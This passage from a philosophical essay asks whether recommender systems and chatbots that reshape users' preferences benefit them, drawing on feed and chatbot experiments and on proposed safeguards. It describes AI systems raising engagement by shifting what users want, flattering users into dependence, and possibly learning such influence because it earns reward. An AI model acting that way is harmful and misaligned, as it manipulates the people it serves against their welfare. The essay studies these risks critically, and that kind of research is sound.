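Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this model but regard influence as natural and inevitable, so they want to govern it rather than avoid it. They object that ParetoUD would likely often recommend inaction in practice, on the grounds that inaction always satisfies it. Inaction does always pass the first test, but it fails the efficiency requirement whenever another policy is better by some reward function and worse by none. Their practical worry still holds in cases like Bob's, where no such policy exists.

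Their own version represents the user's beliefs separately from her preferences. This makes the model better suited to assessing welfare, because a person who learns that a food is unhealthy and stops ordering it may not have changed what she wants for its own sake. They also divide preferences into short-term wants, instrumental goals, identity and values. A desire satisfactionist would leave out the instrumental goals when adding up benefits, but could use the others to represent a wish to be the kind of person who follows the news.

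*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) starts from the opposite assumption, that the user has a fixed "ground-truth" reward function and is still learning what it is. One of its examples is a film recommender whose user doesn't yet know which films she likes. On this approach, the user of the feed was wrong about clips, which were worth 8 to her all along, and the system benefited her by showing her some.

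Both models can fit the same viewing record, but the fall in the value of news from 5 to 1 might give us some reason to choose between them. Trying clips can teach her that she likes them, but she presumably already knew what news was like. If her interest in something familiar collapses after a day of something else, that looks more like a change in her preferences than a discovery about them. A defender of the fixed reward function could answer that she had overrated news because she had nothing to compare it with. This might be true of some users, but a system built on the assumption that it is true of everyone will classify every successful influence as a discovery.

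### Experiments on feeds and chatbots

The argument matters in practice only if these systems can change people's preferences and training leads them to do so because doing so raises their reward. Recent experiments mainly provide evidence about the first condition, and they rarely measure what people want for its own sake.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one. The experiment took place in the summer of 2023 and lasted about seven weeks for each participant; 4,965 people completed it. Among the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise policy issues that Republicans consider important. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations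 into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. An index of their engagement with the platform rose by 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers found no significant effect on party loyalty, hostility between parties or wellbeing.

Switching the algorithm *off* had no comparable effects on people who had been using it. One explanation is that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. This resembles the models in which a system can change someone's preferences but not change them back.

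However, the study measured opinions, engagement and the accounts people followed, not intrinsic desires. The ranking of policy issues comes closest to measuring these desires, but someone may rank inflation higher because she now believes prices are rising faster, even though she cares about the same things as before.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) provides some evidence about how a brief influence can last. In a large field experiment, a platform ran a temporary campaign meant to promote social good. The campaign changed what people did on the platform, and the recommender learned from the new behaviour, which helped keep the platform more engaging after the campaign ended. But the outcome measured was engagement, so users may have wanted the same things all along and just received more of them.

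Chatbots can influence people by agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants. In the longest, which had 1,364 participants, three groups discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, and a fourth group had no chatbot. People usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family rather than to the chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale for the flattering chatbot than for the neutral one (0.19 standard deviations). Users of the flattering chatbot were also less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people.

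The drop in satisfaction resembles the news and clips example, where the system gains partly by making clips more attractive and partly by making news less attractive. In the experiment, the chatbot seems to have made human company slightly less satisfying by comparison. The effect is tiny next to the example's fall from 5 to 1, and the measure was exploratory.

In a separate study, 500 people tried all three chatbots unlabelled, and 54.6 per cent said they would most want to keep talking to the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. These studies measured reliance, satisfaction and choice of chatbot. If people choose a chatbot because it makes them feel understood, they may want that feeling for its own sake, and they already wanted it before the study began.

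*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) similarly found that flattery made people surer they were right in a conflict, less willing to repair it, and more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. These findings concern judgements and intentions, so they don't show a change in intrinsic desires either.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, come closer to measuring wants. They altered the internal activity of an open language model to make its behavior, by degrees, warmer and more relationship-seeking or colder and more formal. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions, which they talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

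At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale of 0 to 100, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Over the month, users of the warm versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and at the end they were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The researchers found no benefit to these users' emotional or social health.

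Kirk and colleagues describe this as "liking" and "wanting" diverging. They classified 23 per cent of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, although both increased for the largest group, 45 per cent. Someone who keeps going back to a chatbot that appeals to her less and less may have only a drive to use it, without what Heathwood calls genuine attraction. On his view, satisfying such a drive does not benefit her. A system that treats her return visits as satisfied desires would then overestimate how much it benefits her.

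It isn't clear that the study measured only a drive, though. Its main sign of wanting was sadness at the end of a conversation, and people are often sad to part from something they find attractive in itself. The intention to seek companionship is also ambiguous, since a person might want companionship for its own sake or to relieve loneliness. So the study is some evidence that a chatbot can create new wants in a month, but its self-reports don't separate intrinsic desires from instrumental ones.

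The researchers themselves made the chatbots flattering or warm, so none of the chatbot experiments tested whether training leads chatbots to influence users because that influence earns reward. The algorithm on X was a real commercial system and increased engagement, but the study doesn't show that it did so by changing users' politics.

### Safeguards and what they assume about welfare

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that developers of adaptive systems should never use engagement as their only measure of welfare. If a system can change how strongly people want things, heavy use is not independent evidence that it is good for them. The paper says that the more a system influences preferences, the stricter the requirements should be for reflective endorsement, disclosure, a chance to contest its influence, reversibility and independent measures of wellbeing.

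One reason to distrust engagement is that preferences count for less when a product has created them. This view restricts which desires count by their origin, and it faces the usual objection that it implies giving a user clips she has come to love would do her little good. But a desire satisfactionist can distrust engagement without accepting that restriction. Clicks and minutes spent may be bad evidence of intrinsic desires, especially if people can be driven to return to things they no longer find attractive.

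Independent measures of wellbeing, such as loneliness, raise a similar question. If the user of the feed has become lonelier, a hedonist can say that this is bad for her in itself. A desire satisfactionist has to say that it matters because she wants company, or wants not to feel lonely. Users usually do want these things, so measuring loneliness is useful on either theory. The hedonist and the desire satisfactionist would disagree only about a user who had stopped minding her loneliness, and a sufficiently influential system might produce such users.

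Kanwal and Tran propose five constraints on what a system may do in pursuit of a user's wellbeing. One is reflective endorsement, which they measure by how dissatisfied the user is with what happened, judged by her preferences at the end. Like Final Reward, this assumes that her last preferences have authority over her earlier ones. The clips pass easily, since by then she values them at 24 and the news she missed at 3. Her endorsement would be better evidence if the system hadn't shaped it, but then we need some other way to tell which influences are acceptable.

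Bounded influence would stop the clips by limiting how far a person's preferences may move from where they would have been under a baseline policy. If we measure the distance by adding the changes in her two values, one day of clips moves her by 4 + 7 = 11. Over three days the total is 22, because her distance is 11 on both the second and third days. Any limit below these figures rules out the clips. Kanwal and Tran describe part of this constraint as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits her distance from the baseline at each time, so it would also stop a slow drift that went too far.

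This approach assumes that the preferences a person would have had anyway deserve special protection. That is plausible if the system would draw her into conspiracy theories, but much less so if she would otherwise have stayed addicted or prejudiced, and Kanwal and Tran accept that intervention may be justified in those cases. They also allow the baseline to vary, so that one might compare an educational program with a human tutor instead of with no teaching. This is sensible, but picking the baseline then means deciding in advance which changes are good for people.

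A further constraint, inner coherence, limits conflict between a user's short-term wants and her deeper commitments. A desire satisfactionist has a reason to care about such conflict, because conflicting desires can't all be satisfied. But the constraint protects the user only while she still has those commitments. If the clips also remove her wish to be well informed, her preferences become perfectly coherent, much like those of someone leaving the desire machine.

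Epistemic integrity requires that the system not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences. This requirement fits theories on which only informed desires count. It should also appeal to defenders of simpler desire theories, because false beliefs often lead people to pursue things that don't get them what they intrinsically want. Alice's assistant might violate it by telling her that fast food won't harm her. The feed needn't violate it, since the user could know everything about clips and news and still come to prefer clips.

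The last of the five constraints, empowerment under uncertainty, requires the system to preserve a person's options when it is unclear what she wants. Designers have to assume less about welfare to adopt it than to adopt the other constraints, because options are useful on most theories of welfare. In the example, it favours starting with news, since she can still move to clips later but can't easily regain her interest in news. But if applied too strictly, it would discourage her from trying anything that might change her, including parenthood or a difficult art.

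*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns against this kind of freezing on the grounds that anchoring people to their current values may prevent the transformative experiences through which values often change. It cites Pettigrew's proposal to combine the values of a person's past, present and future selves, which assumes that each self has some claim. But Pettigrew designed his rule for someone deciding about her own life. A feed that applied it would help to determine which future self exists and would then count that self's preferences in favour of having created it. At the least, someone other than the system would have to set the weights, and a company that earns more from clips has an interest in setting $\alpha$ above four-sevenths.

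If the change is reversible, we seem to avoid choosing between the user's earlier and later selves, because she can go back if she regrets it. However, a user who has come to love clips won't want to go back, and the results from X suggest that turning an algorithm off may not undo its effects. If we think she should be able to recover her old interests even when she doesn't now miss them, we are giving some authority to preferences she has lost.

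A more direct approach is to tell the user about the likely change beforehand and ask whether she wants it. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model so that a person's reward function also assigns values to changes in that function. The user could then give a low value to becoming someone who no longer cares about news, just as Paul the artist doesn't want to become indifferent to art. This assumes that desires about one's future desires count towards welfare, which most desire satisfactionists can accept.

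But desire theories differ on how long such a desire counts. Under the overlap requirement, her wish to keep caring about news has no weight once the clips have removed it, so at most the system frustrates it briefly. Her refusal then provides little welfare-based reason to hold back, though there may be a separate duty to respect what she said. A theory that counts lost desires can explain why ignoring her refusal would be bad for *her*, but it would also have to count a teenager's wish never to outgrow the clips she loves.
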